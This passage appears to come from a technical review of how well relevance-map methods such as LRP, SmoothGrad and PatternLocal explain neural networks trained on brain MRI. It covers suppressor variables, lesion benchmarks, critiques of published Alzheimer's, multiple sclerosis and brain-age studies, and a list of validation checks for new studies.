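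Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods*, used eye tracking to record where five radiologists looked on chest X-rays. They compared this with Grad-CAM maps and with maps from a network with a built-in attention mechanism. On one measure, the Grad-CAM maps matched a radiologist's gaze about as well as another radiologist's gaze did. The study did not test LRP. Doctors may more readily accept a map that resembles a radiologist's gaze, but radiologists also look at places they then dismiss as normal, and the network may not have used the regions they looked at.

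*Saliency-Bench* (2023), a collection of data sets and software for testing visual explanations, has separate metrics for alignment and faithfulness. Alignment is agreement with human annotations, and faithfulness is agreement with the network's behaviour, which tests such as pixel-flipping measure. Scores against radiologists' outlines measure alignment.

### Inserting the answer compared with changing the target

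| | Inserted lesions | Corrected target | Expert's outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| What determines the ground truth | The researchers' drawing | A statistical correction, checked by masking | A clinician's judgement |
| Precision of the border | Exact | About 2 millimetres | Varies between experts |
| Scans | Altered | Unaltered | Unaltered |
| Can the rest of the image predict the answer? | No | Hardly, for nine of ten targets | Unknown |

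Inserted lesions have the most exact ground truth but are also the least natural. Oliveira and colleagues designed theirs to resemble white matter hyperintensities, which become more common with age and look bright on FLAIR scans. However, the study used T1-weighted scans, where the same damage is usually dark or hard to see. The slices came from healthy people under 40, in whom such lesions are uncommon. Doctors also don't need to sort lesions into round and irregular ones, and Oliveira and colleagues concede that this task has no direct physiological basis.

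A lesion also changes only one area of the brain, whereas Alzheimer's disease slightly changes many regions at once. A network that diagnoses Alzheimer's therefore has to weigh many weak signs against each other. A network that detects lesions needs less of the kind of subtraction that z+ handles badly.

The two designs therefore test for different mistakes. Inserted lesions are brighter than their surroundings, so a method that tends to highlight bright or sharply outlined areas will find them. In the test based on the corrected brightness of the putamen, the same tendency makes the method highlight the wrong place, because the putamen is inconspicuous and lies near a ventricle with strong edges. LRP could pass the first test and fail the second for this reason.

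Adding decoys to the lesion images could make them a stricter test for false positives than they have been so far. A decoy could be a bright ring that appears equally often in both classes and is unrelated to the shape of the lesions. *EXACT* includes a data set with a two-blob decoy, but its images measure only 8 × 8 pixels and contain no anatomy.

With inserted lesions, researchers can also check the network directly, because they still have the original slice. They could remove one lesion or one decoy, run the network again and compare the change in output with the relevance LRP gave that spot. This would separate LRP's errors from relevance that reflects the network's behaviour. Neither Budding and colleagues nor Oliveira and colleagues report trying this.

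## When a model really uses a region outside the target

Siegel and colleagues treat relevance far from the target as a fault of the explanation method. The main objection is that a network may benefit from using distant tissue, and a correct map would then have to show it. The tissue could help the network remove noise, or it could happen to predict the label in that data set.

### An input that helps without being informative

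Suppose a network estimates y from two measurements, x₁ = y + s and x₂ = s, where s is a disturbance independent of y, such as the scanner offset in the earlier example. x₂ alone contains no information about y. If s has three times the standard deviation of y, the best linear estimate from x₁ alone has an R² of only 0.1. But x₁ − x₂ equals y exactly, so the two measurements together give an R² of 1.

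For a scan with y = 1 and s = 3, the inputs are 4 and 3, and the output is 1. LRP-0 gives x₁ a relevance of 4 and x₂ a relevance of −3, so 43 percent of the absolute relevance falls on an input that carries no information about y. The network does depend on x₂, since setting it to zero raises the output from 1 to 4, so this is not a method error. In the earlier two-input network, by contrast, the ventricle's two effects cancelled and the output did not depend on it.

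SmoothGrad also marks x₂, since the gradient is 1 for x₁ and −1 for x₂. The z+ rule gives x₁ all the relevance, but this seemingly better result depends on the value of s. With s = −3, the inputs are −2 and −3 and the output is still 1, but only x₂ contributes positively, so z+ gives all the relevance to x₂, the suppressor.

A 2014 paper by Stefan Haufe, Frank Meinecke and others, *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, drew attention to this problem. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out a more general case, in which both measurements are noisy and only x₁ contains the signal. If the noise has standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and correlation c, the weights of the best linear classifier satisfy

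w₂ / w₁ = −c · σ₁ / σ₂

If c = 0.8 and σ₁ is three times σ₂, the uninformative input has 2.4 times the weight of the informative one. Looking only at the strongest values in a map therefore does not exclude suppressors.

Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, tested LRP on such data. They generated 100 sets of 1,000 images, each 8 × 8 pixels. A signal that differed between two classes occupied the upper left and lower left corners. A distractor unrelated to the class occupied the upper left and upper right, so a classifier could use the upper right to remove the distractor from the upper left. The networks they explained had a single layer, so problems specific to deep networks could not have affected the results.

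Both LRP-0 and the alpha-beta rule (2, 1) gave substantial relevance to the upper right corner, even when the classifier was nearly perfect. That corner got more relevance than the lower left, where the signal appeared without the distractor. Klaus-Robert Müller, who helped introduce LRP, co-wrote the paper.

### Why the corrected targets contain a suppressor

The UK Biobank targets have the same structure. A corrected phenotype is r = y − g, where y is the raw measurement and g is the part of y that a regression predicts from the rest of the brain. The target region therefore shows y = r + g, and the rest of the brain shows g. The regression makes r and g uncorrelated. These are the equations for x₁ and x₂, with g as the disturbance. The correction removed proxies from the task but made the rest of the brain a suppressor.

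One of the two people in the earlier example had a hippocampus of 4.0 cubic centimetres, but the regression predicted 4.4. If a network computed this difference, the hippocampus would contribute 4.0 and the rest of the brain −4.4. A perfect map would have slightly more than half of its absolute relevance outside the target.

Siegel and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their supplement. They even count it as an advantage of the corrected targets, since doctors also have to judge the size of a brain region against the general shrinkage that comes with age. They answer the objection by calling suppressors "a rather technical insight of model behavior" and arguing that biomedical maps should give priority to regions directly related to the target.

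That answer changes what the test measures. A method that marks a suppressor now fails because its map is unhelpful to a biomedical reader, even if the map describes the network correctly. SmoothGrad would also have to fail, since it marks x₂ as readily as LRP-0 does, so its good scores can't mean that it rejects suppressors in general.

A better defence of the test is that a diffuse suppressor would hardly affect the scores of a faithful method. Suppose the network reads g evenly from the whole brain. The −4.4 then spreads over about 1.2 million voxels, while the hippocampus has about 4,000 voxels for its 4.0. An average voxel in the hippocampus would have about 270 times the relevance, in magnitude, of one elsewhere. The cutoff at the 99th percentile would remove most of this faint background.

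The objection is stronger if the network reads g from one conspicuous region, such as the ventricles. Relevance there would then be correct rather than an artefact of LRP.

SmoothGrad's near-zero false positive rate for the hippocampus is evidence against the model using other regions, but a large structure can affect the estimate even if no single voxel in it has much effect. If each additional cubic centimetre of ventricle lowered the expected hippocampal volume by 0.01 cubic centimetres, a voxel at the ventricle's wall would have about a hundredth of the effect of one at the edge of the hippocampus, too little to show up. Ventricles that were 20 cubic centimetres larger would still lower the estimate by 0.2 cubic centimetres.

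The ventricles could therefore still be a suppressor, but this doesn't explain LRP's bright spots. LRP-0 would multiply the tiny gradient at the ventricle's wall by a voxel value of at most a few units, so the wall would still be far dimmer than the hippocampus.

### What the model uses or what is related to the target

Siegel and colleagues' answer is one side of a wider dispute about what makes a map correct. Wilming and colleagues (2021) distinguish inputs that influence a model from inputs that are statistically associated with the target. In the example, x₁ and x₂ both influence the model, but only x₁ is associated with y. Wilming and colleagues argue that only associated inputs should count as important, because that is how people read the maps.

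*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) bases its argument on the statistical association property: any input that a method marks as important must be statistically dependent on the target. LRP, gradients, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values all lack this property.

A disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age illustrates the danger. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a good model corrects for age, but a relevance map that marks age could mislead a doctor about who is at risk. Similarly, in a hiring model, high relevance on an applicant's sex could mean that the model uses sex to predict performance or that it removes the influence of sex from some other measurement, and a regulator can't tell which from the relevance alone.

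Pixel-flipping does not help here, because deleting x₂ makes the estimates worse and a method therefore scores better for marking it. Haufe and colleagues question whether a model like this "uses" x₂ at all. If the disturbance grows from 3 to 5, x₁ becomes 6, x₂ becomes 5 and the output is still 1. Editing the reference patch in a stored scan would change the estimate, but scanning the person on a machine with a different offset would not. Much of the disagreement comes from whether "depends on the patch" refers to the first kind of change or the second.

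Association should not be the only standard, though, because a map of the correlation between each voxel and the disease would satisfy it perfectly and would be the same for every network. Haufe and colleagues implicitly accept this when they call association necessary but not sufficient. In the experiment with tiny images, the two best methods for single images (PatternNet and PatternAttribution) produced maps that barely resembled the images they were meant to explain. Wilming and colleagues suspect that the overall statistics of the training data dominated those maps.

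A model can also fail because a suppressor changes. Suppose a software update removes the scanner's offset from the reference patch but not from the putamen. Then x₂ is 0, and the network returns 4 instead of 1. An engineer looking for the fault needs a map that shows x₂.

The definition also misses interactions between inputs, because it considers one input at a time. Suppose a label is positive when two independent inputs have the same sign and negative otherwise, and each input is equally likely to be positive or negative. Knowing one input then doesn't help predict the label, so neither input is associated with it, although together they determine it. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge in their 2023 paper that the definition covers only single features, and they leave interactions to future work.

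Haufe and colleagues recognize that different users may need different kinds of map. A developer who wants to delete unused inputs needs to know every input the model uses. A physician worried about confounding needs to know why an input predicts the disease, which no method can work out from the network alone. Haufe and colleagues want researchers to define the question formally, then design a method to answer it and test that method on data with a known answer.

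### PatternLocal

Keeping suppressors out of a map requires the data as well as the model. For linear models, the 2014 paper proposed the Pattern method, which replaces each input's weight with the covariance between that input and the model's output. In the example, the output is y and x₂ has zero covariance with it, so x₂ drops out of the map while x₁ stays.

A deep network has no single weight for each input. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* therefore applies the idea to a linear approximation of the network around one image. The method is called PatternLocal, and on brain slices it works as follows:

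1. Divide the slice into superpixels, which are small patches of similar brightness.
2. Make many copies of the slice with random superpixels blanked out, and run the network on each copy.
3. Fit a linear model that predicts the network's output from which superpixels are present. Its weights w are the explanation that LIME, an older method, would return.
4. Apply these weights to other real slices from the data set, described by the same superpixels. This gives each slice an approximate output ỹ.
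5. Give more weight to slices that resemble the one under explanation, and compute how each superpixel's value hⱼ varies with ỹ across them:

aⱼ = Cov(hⱼ, ỹ) / (Var(ỹ) + λ)

The constant λ keeps the result stable when there are few similar slices. Step 5 uses ỹ instead of the true label because using the true label would give an explanation of the task rather than the network.

The paper demonstrates PatternLocal on three inputs, x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d. The label is the sign of s₁ · s₂. An ideal model computes (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), which removes d. For s₁ = 2, s₂ = 1 and d = 1, the gradient is 1, 2 and 1, so the suppressor x₃ looks as important as x₁. PatternLocal instead gives values proportional to 1, 2 and 0.

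But the proof uses covariances from the whole data set. If step 5 counts only very similar examples, the inputs hardly vary together among them, and x₃ regains some of its weight. The method therefore needs examples from beyond a scan's immediate neighbourhood to identify a suppressor, even though it is meant to explain that scan locally.

Its results on the slices with round and irregular lesions are mixed. The table shows the share of importance outside the lesions and the earth mover's distance, which measures how far the importance would have to move to match the lesion mask. Lower is better for both. The "strongest" columns include only values above 0.9, where the maximum is 1.

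| Method | Outside lesions, all values | Distance, all values | Outside lesions, strongest | Distance, strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| LIME | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.98 | 0.20 |
| Gradient | 0.93 | 0.12 | 0.80 | 0.17 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.17 |

PatternLocal's strongest importance values are clearly better than LIME's and lie closer to the lesions than any other method's. But on average, Integrated Gradients puts much less importance outside the lesions than PatternLocal does, although its results vary widely from slice to slice. The paper's conclusion that PatternLocal "consistently outperforms existing methods" does not fit these figures. Some of the misplaced importance comes from superpixels that extend past a lesion's border.

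The comparison also depended on knowing where the lesions were. The researchers tuned PatternLocal's settings on separate slices by comparing its maps with the lesion masks, which nobody could do for a real disease. They did not test LRP. Brain scans suit PatternLocal in one respect, because registration provides the alignment it needs.

### Telling a shortcut from a method error

PatternLocal would leave a shortcut in the map because a shortcut is associated with the label. Two experiments can answer the questions in the earlier table of reasons for unexpected relevance. The first is to train a new network on the highlighted region alone, and the second is to change that region in test scans and rerun the original network.

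| New network trained on the region alone | Original network after the region changes | Likely reason for the relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Better than chance | Output changes | Shortcut, proxy or real sign of disease |
| At chance | Output changes | Suppressor |
| At chance | Output stays the same | Method error |
| Better than chance | Output stays the same | Method error in an informative region |

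An input that is informative only in combination with others would look like a suppressor here. Separating a shortcut from a real sign of disease also requires testing the network on data where the suspected shortcut no longer predicts the label. Clark and colleagues could do this easily with their watermarks, but in brain imaging it usually means finding scans from another hospital or processing the existing ones differently.

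In the skull-stripping study of T1-weighted scans, described earlier, the networks did about as well on black-and-white scans as on greyscale ones, so shape is informative, and one can't dismiss relevance along the brain's outline as a method error. But black-and-white scans can also preserve the shape of the ventricles. Training on solid silhouettes, with every voxel inside the outline set to 1, would isolate the outline.

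That retraining also does not establish what the greyscale networks relied on, since a new network may learn to use shape because nothing else is left. Finding out whether the original networks used shape would require testing them on scans with altered outlines and intact tissue. Even a clear result would need careful interpretation, because the outline depends on both the stripping software and real shrinkage of the brain.

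A second study by the same group, *Identifying Alzheimer's Disease Prediction Strategies of Convolutional Neural Network Classifiers* (Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues, 2025), compared ways of preparing scans. It used R2* maps, which show how quickly the MRI signal decays at each point. In grey matter, the decay rate closely follows the amount of iron, and people with Alzheimer's often have more iron in the basal ganglia, a group of deep structures that includes the putamen and caudate. The study included 226 scans from 117 patients and 226 from 219 controls.

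They trained the same kind of network in three ways, each on ten random splits of the data:

| Training | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Whole head | 64.2% | 53.5–76.9% |
| Skull-stripped | 77.0% | 64.9–85.7% |
| Whole head, with relevance guidance | 75.9% | 67.9–85.8% |

During training, relevance guidance adds a penalty when the network's LRP map has relevance outside the brain. The network still receives the whole head as input.

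Skull stripping seems to have raised accuracy, although the intervals overlap. One explanation is that the skull and other tissue made it harder for a network with few training scans to learn useful features. Another is that stripping added information, because the software derived each brain mask from the person's T1-weighted scan, so the outline in the stripped R2* map came partly from a different image. This second explanation is less necessary because the guided network reached nearly the same accuracy without a stripped outline in its input.

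The maps differed more than the accuracies. Tinauer and colleagues aligned the maps to a standard brain and then grouped similar ones. Only the guided network's groups matched the diagnoses. One group contained only patients and had more relevance in the right basal ganglia, while another contained mostly controls and had equal relevance on both sides. Before alignment, the stripped network's maps suggested that it relied more on the brain mask and on volume. The researchers conclude that guidance helps a network capture more biologically meaningful patterns.

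That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Guidance trains the network to produce LRP maps with relevance inside the brain, so finding relevance there doesn't independently confirm it. The network could reduce the penalty by relying on different tissue, or by rearranging its weights so that the map changes more than its decisions do. The higher accuracy suggests that at least some of the change in the maps reflected a change in the decisions, but it doesn't identify the basal ganglia as the cause.

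The maps also used the z+ rule in every layer. The network had no batch normalisation and only negative biases, so it avoided two known complications of that rule. But z+ still gives a larger share of the relevance to larger input values, and tissue with more iron has larger values on an R2* map. Some of the difference in relevance between patients and controls could therefore come directly from the scans, whatever the later layers do with them.

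Masking the basal ganglia and retraining the network would show how well it can predict the diagnosis from the rest of the brain. Replacing a patient's basal ganglia with a matched control's and running the guided network again would show whether its diagnosis depends on them. The published comparison includes neither test, so the relevance in the basal ganglia could reflect disease-related iron, another difference between the two groups, or the propagation rule.

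## What the published LRP findings on brain disease can bear

Most of the best-known LRP studies of brain disease and ageing used the positive-only rule (z+) or a rule set much like those that produced many false positives on the UK Biobank scans. Siegel and colleagues think the findings of such studies may need to be re-evaluated, especially where a study makes strong claims about exactly where the relevance lies. How much of a finding still holds depends on what it claims and how the researchers checked it.

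### The rules behind the maps

Böhle and colleagues chose z+ for their 2019 work on Alzheimer's disease, *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation for Explaining Deep Neural Network Decisions*. They argued that any healthy-looking patch of brain lowers the network's score for Alzheimer's. If LRP counted this negative evidence, a small damaged structure surrounded by healthy tissue would lose relevance, even though early Alzheimer's can be highly localised. This argument holds for evidence that the network simply adds up, but it fails when a negative contribution cancels a positive one from the same place, because z+ still shows the positive contribution on the map.

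Dyrba, Hanzig and colleagues (2021), in *Improving 3D convolutional neural network comprehensibility via interactive visualization of relevance maps*, also studied Alzheimer's and used z+ in the convolutional layers, but their network's input was unusual. They extracted a grey matter map from each scan, then subtracted from every voxel the value expected in a healthy person of the same age, sex and head size, scanned at the same field strength. Zero in these images means "normal" rather than "black", and the subtraction should remove most of the edges that all brains share. Image contrast may therefore distort the relevance maps less than it does with ordinary scans.

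The main exception to the use of z+ is *Uncovering convolutional neural network decisions for diagnosing multiple sclerosis on conventional MRI* (Eitel, Soehler and colleagues, 2019). They trained a network to distinguish 76 people with multiple sclerosis from 71 healthy controls on FLAIR scans, and used the epsilon rule with ε = 0.001, which keeps negative contributions almost in full. The main criticism of z+ therefore does not apply.

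The two brain-age studies are by largely the same group. The 2022 study, which included the artificial heads, set α to 1. *The utility of explainable AI for MRI analysis* (Hofmann, Goltermann and colleagues, 2025) examined maps from more than 1,800 people aged 18 to 82. It identifies its rules only as "LRPSequentialPresetA", a preset in a software library, so readers have to look up the formulas in the library.

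Leonardsen, Persson and colleagues (2024) made the most thorough checks, in *Constructing personalized characterizations of structural brain aberrations in patients with dementia*. They used the epsilon rule in the last layer, alpha-beta in the middle and the flat rule in the first two layers, then set all negative relevance to zero. This resembles the rule sets with a flat first layer. Those rule sets produced fewer false positives than the others on the UK Biobank scans, but still produced many.

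| Study | Main rule | Claim about location | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Böhle and colleagues, Alzheimer's | z+ | Temporal lobe, including the hippocampus | Brain atlas, hippocampal volume |
| Eitel and colleagues, multiple sclerosis | Epsilon | Lesions behind the ventricles, corpus callosum, thalamus | Retraining with the lesions filled in |
| Dyrba and colleagues, Alzheimer's | z+ | Hippocampus above all | Hippocampal volume, simulated shrinkage in one person |
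| The 2022 study, brain age | z+ | White matter lesions, tissue around the ventricles | Artificial heads, lesion masks |
| Hofmann and colleagues, brain age | Software preset | Ventricles, cerebellum, much of the cortex | Size of each region |
| Leonardsen and colleagues, dementia | Alpha-beta | Nucleus accumbens, amygdala, parahippocampal gyrus | Meta-analysis, null maps, masking |

### Agreement with known anatomy

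Agreement with known anatomy is the weakest of these checks because it rules out a randomly scattered map but not one that follows strong edges.

The hippocampus lies in the floor of the temporal horn, a narrow extension of the lateral ventricle. When the hippocampus shrinks, the horn widens. If an LRP map follows the border between tissue and fluid regardless of what the network uses, it will have relevance along the wall of the horn in everyone, and probably more in patients, whose horns are wider. Smoothing and imperfect registration will carry some of this relevance into the hippocampus, and the map will look like what is expected in Alzheimer's disease.

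The strength of the evidence depends on how much more likely the observation is if the map is right than if it is wrong. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a correct map marks the hippocampus in 90 percent of patients and an edge-following map marks it in 60 percent. Relevance in the hippocampus then raises the odds that the map is correct by a factor of only 1.5. If the expected region were far from any strong edge, and the edge-following map marked it in 5 percent of patients, the factor would be 18.

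Many other regions in the table have the same problem. The amygdala lies at the tip of the temporal horn, the corpus callosum forms much of the roof of the lateral ventricles, and the thalamus borders two of the ventricles. The lesions that Eitel and colleagues emphasise are right beside the ventricles' rear horns.

Leonardsen and colleagues, by contrast, did not find the hippocampus among their most relevant regions. This surprised them, and they thought the way the network works was a more likely cause than the disease. The network's filters cover more than one structure, and detecting shrinkage requires information from the gaps around a structure. This explanation is plausible, but it means that the map can show only the approximate location of a relevant structure. The same imprecision must then apply to studies in which the map does highlight the hippocampus.

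### Correlation with the size of a region

A somewhat better check is whether relevance in a region correlates with damage to that region. Böhle and colleagues found a correlation of −0.56 between hippocampal volume and hippocampal relevance among correctly classified patients. Dyrba and colleagues found −0.87 across the participants in one validation sample.

Part of this correlation comes from conservation, the property that a map's relevance adds up, at least roughly, to the network's score for the disease. People with a small hippocampus tend to have higher scores, so LRP has more relevance to distribute in their scans. Even a map that spread relevance evenly over the brain would show more of it in a small hippocampus. Dyrba and colleagues also correlated hippocampal volume with the relevance of the whole brain and found a correlation of −0.62. The correlation within the hippocampus is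 stronger, so total relevance does not fully explain it.

Their measurements also overlap in another way. They calculated hippocampal volume from the same grey matter maps that went into the network, with the same correction for age and the other factors. The volume is therefore essentially the sum of the network's input values inside the hippocampus mask. z+ uses input values to divide relevance, so some of the correlation may come from this overlap. The overlap can't explain all of it, because the correlation ranged from −0.44 to −0.88 among ten networks trained on different parts of the data.

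Conservation also weakens one of Böhle and colleagues' arguments for LRP, that its maps showed little relevance for Alzheimer's in healthy people. Healthy people have low Alzheimer's scores, so there is little relevance to distribute. When Böhle and colleagues varied β from 0 to 1, the maps stayed similar and only became sparser at higher values. But both ends of this range belong to the family of rules that converged in Sixt and colleagues' experiments, so the maps could share the same error.

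In the brain-age data of Hofmann and colleagues, the strongest correlation was between the volume of the right lateral ventricle and the relevance there (r = 0.69). In 42 of 68 cortical regions, people with thinner cortex had higher relevance, with an average correlation of −0.20. These are simple correlations across almost the whole adult lifespan. Older people get higher age estimates, and thus more relevance in total. They also have wider ventricles and thinner cortex, so relevance and anatomy would correlate in many regions even if LRP distributed the relevance badly.

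They also summed the relevance over each region, so a larger ventricle can have a higher total. This effect works against the reported correlation in shrinking grey matter, so the weaker grey matter results are more convincing in that respect.

Their test of perivascular spaces, small fluid-filled channels around blood vessels, was better designed. It compared voxels in and around these channels with the rest of the same person's brain, so differences in total relevance between people could not affect the result. On T1-weighted scans the channels had no more relevance than the brain average, although their volume increases with age.

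### The meta-analysis and the null maps

Leonardsen and colleagues matched 854 people with dementia to 854 controls by scanning site, age and sex. Each person's map came from a network trained without that person's scans. The networks ranked a random patient above a random control about 91 percent of the time. The researchers then averaged the maps of the 697 patients whom the networks classified correctly.

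They collected 3,692 brain coordinates at which earlier MRI studies had reported differences related to dementia. The software treats each coordinate as a blurred spot and keeps the places where spots from different experiments overlap more often than expected by chance. Wang and colleagues had used the same approach in 2023 to compare heatmaps of Alzheimer's disease with a meta-analysis. Such a comparison is more objective than judging a heatmap by eye, but a method that follows the edges of the ventricles could still match the literature fairly well.

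Leonardsen and colleagues addressed this problem with three kinds of null map, made by applying the same LRP procedure to a network or an image that should hold no information about dementia. They made the first kind by giving the dementia network random noise instead of scans, and the second by giving real scans to a network with random weights. The third and most realistic kind came from a network trained to tell men from women.

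| Source of the map | Correlation with the meta-analysis | Average drop in the dementia score after masking |
|---|---|---|
| Dementia network | 0.64 | 0.231 |
| Network for men and women | 0.41 | 0.009 |
| Network with random weights | 0.40 | 0.002 |
| Dementia network, noise as input | 0.12 | −0.001 |

Maps from a network that had learned nothing correlated at 0.40 with the results of 124 articles. Without these null maps, a similar correlation for a disease network could easily be mistaken for moderate support. Brain shape and brightness, together with the map processing, are apparently enough to produce a correlation of this size, so only the rise from about 0.4 to 0.64 can count in favour of the dementia maps.

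That rise is good evidence that the maps depend on what the network learned, but it doesn't rule out every error of the method. The dementia network may detect ventricle width and then correct for it in a later layer. If so, alpha-beta could leave false relevance on the ventricles that the network that classifies sex would not have. The published comparison also covers the whole map, so it does not establish which regions exceed their null values.

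### Removing the marked regions

The last column of the table comes from a stronger test, which changes the scan and measures the effect on the network. It worked as follows:

1. Find the voxel with the highest relevance.
2. Replace a cube of 15 × 15 × 15 voxels around it with random noise.
3. Run the dementia network again and record its score, which ranges from 0 to 1.
4. Remove the cube from the relevance map and repeat, for 20 rounds.

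The average score was 0.89 before masking and, judging by the reported drop, about 0.66 over the rounds. Together, the 20 cubes fill at most 67,500 voxels, or around 6 percent of a brain at 1 millimetre resolution. Training had included such cubes of noise, so their novelty alone is unlikely to explain the drop.

The strongest spots in the LRP maps, taken together, passed this test, which is evidence that they mark regions the network depends on. The UK Biobank results put in doubt whether LRP maps do this. Leonardsen and colleagues call the test circular because the regions important to a model will naturally drive its predictions, but it is circular only as evidence about dementia.

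The masking test is less informative about false positives. If half of the marked places were false, masking the other half would still lower the score. The researchers also didn't place cubes according to SmoothGrad or the meta-analysis, so the test can't show whether LRP did well or only better than maps with no connection to dementia.

Eitel and colleagues found 9.71 percent of the relevance in lesions, which covered 0.44 percent of the image volume in the training data. On its own this is weak evidence, because lesions are bright on FLAIR scans and the epsilon rule tends to assign more relevance to large values. They also made maps with an untrained network and found only tiny, scattered relevance. But an untrained network can have a small output, which would make its relevance small everywhere. They don't report what share of that relevance fell in the lesions.

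In their better test, they filled the lesions with the average brightness of nearby healthy white matter and trained the network again. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy rates for patients and controls, fell from 87 to 70 percent. So the lesions held information that the rest of the brain could not fully replace, although the rest was informative too. The maps are the only evidence for the more specific claim that the network counted lesions behind the ventricles as evidence for the disease and ignored those in front or counted them against it. Filling the two groups of lesions separately in the test scans, without retraining, would test this claim.

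Dyrba and colleagues simulated shrinkage by halving the grey matter values in a cube and moving the cube through the brain. The places where this raised the network's probability of disease matched the average relevance maps. This is the right kind of test, but they ran it on one healthy person, and the 30-millimetre cube had several times the volume of a hippocampus.

### When attribution methods disagree

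Böhle and colleagues also explained their Alzheimer's network with guided backpropagation, a gradient method that sets negative gradients to zero at each ReLU. Both methods mostly marked regions known to change in the disease. But the LRP maps had much more relevance in patients than in healthy people, while the guided backpropagation maps of the two groups looked much alike. Guided backpropagation values in the hippocampus also had almost no correlation with hippocampal volume (0.10, compared with −0.56 for LRP). Böhle and colleagues counted these differences in LRP's favour, although conservation could produce part of them and there was no ground truth to show which method was more accurate.

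In Siegel and colleagues' brain-age comparison of 142 people with multiple sclerosis and matched controls, the methods led to opposite conclusions. The ventricles mattered more to the estimate in patients under LRP and Excitation Backprop, but less under SmoothGrad, DeepLIFT and input × gradient. The maps show only differences that remained significant after correction for multiple testing, so statistical significance does not prevent such contradictions.

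Siegel and colleagues conclude that both explanations cannot be true. This does not quite follow, because the methods measure different things. Both could be right if the estimated age rises with ventricle size but levels off once the ventricles are very wide. A patient's ventricles might then contribute many years to the estimate, while a further change in their size would hardly affect it. LRP would correctly show more relevance, and SmoothGrad would correctly show less. However, this account is not very convincing, because DeepLIFT's result agreed with SmoothGrad's. DeepLIFT compares the scan with a reference, so it should also have registered the large contribution.

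Counting how many methods agree does not help either, because the methods are not independent. Excitation Backprop is a version of LRP, and SmoothGrad and input × gradient both depend on the gradient. The UK Biobank test is a reason to trust SmoothGrad more, but it used other prediction targets and included no patients with multiple sclerosis. There is no ground truth for this case, but one could digitally narrow the ventricles in the patients' scans, widen them in the controls' scans, and measure how much the age estimates change.

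### Claims that survive a high false positive rate

Of the published findings, those that predict disease from the whole relevance map hold up best against LRP's false positives. Leonardsen and colleagues followed 1,138 people with mild cognitive impairment, 304 of whom developed dementia. They compressed each relevance map into 64 numbers and used them to predict who would have dementia five years later. The network's score alone gave an AUC of 0.889, and adding the 64 numbers raised it to 0.903 (p = 0.035).

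When the goal is to predict decline, a map is just a set of measurements computed from the scan, and accuracy in people left out of the training directly tests how well those measurements predict. False relevance might even improve the prediction, since it carries information about decline if it grows with the width of the ventricles. The small gain in accuracy is therefore not evidence that the maps mark the right places.

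A study that finds **differences between groups** can conclude that the maps of patients and controls differ consistently, but not that the network relies more on the region where they differ. Subtracting one group's average map from the other's removes a false spot that is the same in both. It does not remove a false spot that grows with the ventricles, because disease enlarges the ventricles and the spot is therefore larger in patients.

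The groups should also have similar scores, or conservation alone will create a difference between them. Leonardsen and colleagues accounted for this by grouping people by the network's score. Before the grouping, 37 of their 64 numbers were associated with whether people stayed free of a dementia diagnosis, and 29 still were afterwards.

Comparing maps between networks is safer than comparing them between groups of people. When the dementia network and the network that tells men from women process the same scans, contrast and brightness are identical, so any difference between the maps must come from the networks.

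LRP maps cannot support a claim about **a named region in one patient**. In the UK Biobank test, all four standard rule sets often marked a region far from the hippocampus when the target was hippocampal volume, so someone who sees two bright regions on one patient's map cannot tell which, if either, is false.

Böhle and colleagues make a claim of this kind about individual "fingerprints". They showed one patient with relevance mainly in the temporal lobe and another with much of it in frontal areas, and suggested that such patterns might reveal stages or subtypes of Alzheimer's. But they had picked these two patients because their maps differed most among those the network classified with high confidence, and choosing the most different pair also favours maps with large errors.

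A map also doesn't show whether a diagnosis is wrong. Leonardsen and colleagues could not distinguish the maps of patients the network had missed from the maps of healthy people it had classified correctly.

### Checks for a new study

A new study that wants to name a brain region needs more than a plausible map. The following checks are roughly in order of effort:

1. Report the rule and its parameters for every layer, the brightness that counts as zero, and the handling of batch normalisation.
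2. Compute input × gradient and SmoothGrad maps for the same network. If they contradict the LRP map about a region, the region should not appear among the findings.
3. Make null maps with random weights, with an unrelated label such as sex, and with shuffled diagnoses. Compare them with the real map region by region.
4. Train several networks on different parts of the data and keep only the regions that recur. Recurrence does not exclude an error of the rule, but it does exclude an accident of training.
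5. Alter the named region in the test scans and rerun the original network. Make the same change in a region that has equally strong edges but little relevance.
6. Retrain without the region to find out whether the rest of the brain holds the same information.
7. Train the same type of network on a target with a known location, such as a corrected phenotype, and count the false positives with exactly the same LRP settings.

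A study of 147 people can't run the last check, since Siegel and colleagues trained each of these networks on more than 36,000 scans. A small study could use a network already trained on the UK Biobank, as long as the network has the same architecture and the scans go through the same preprocessing.
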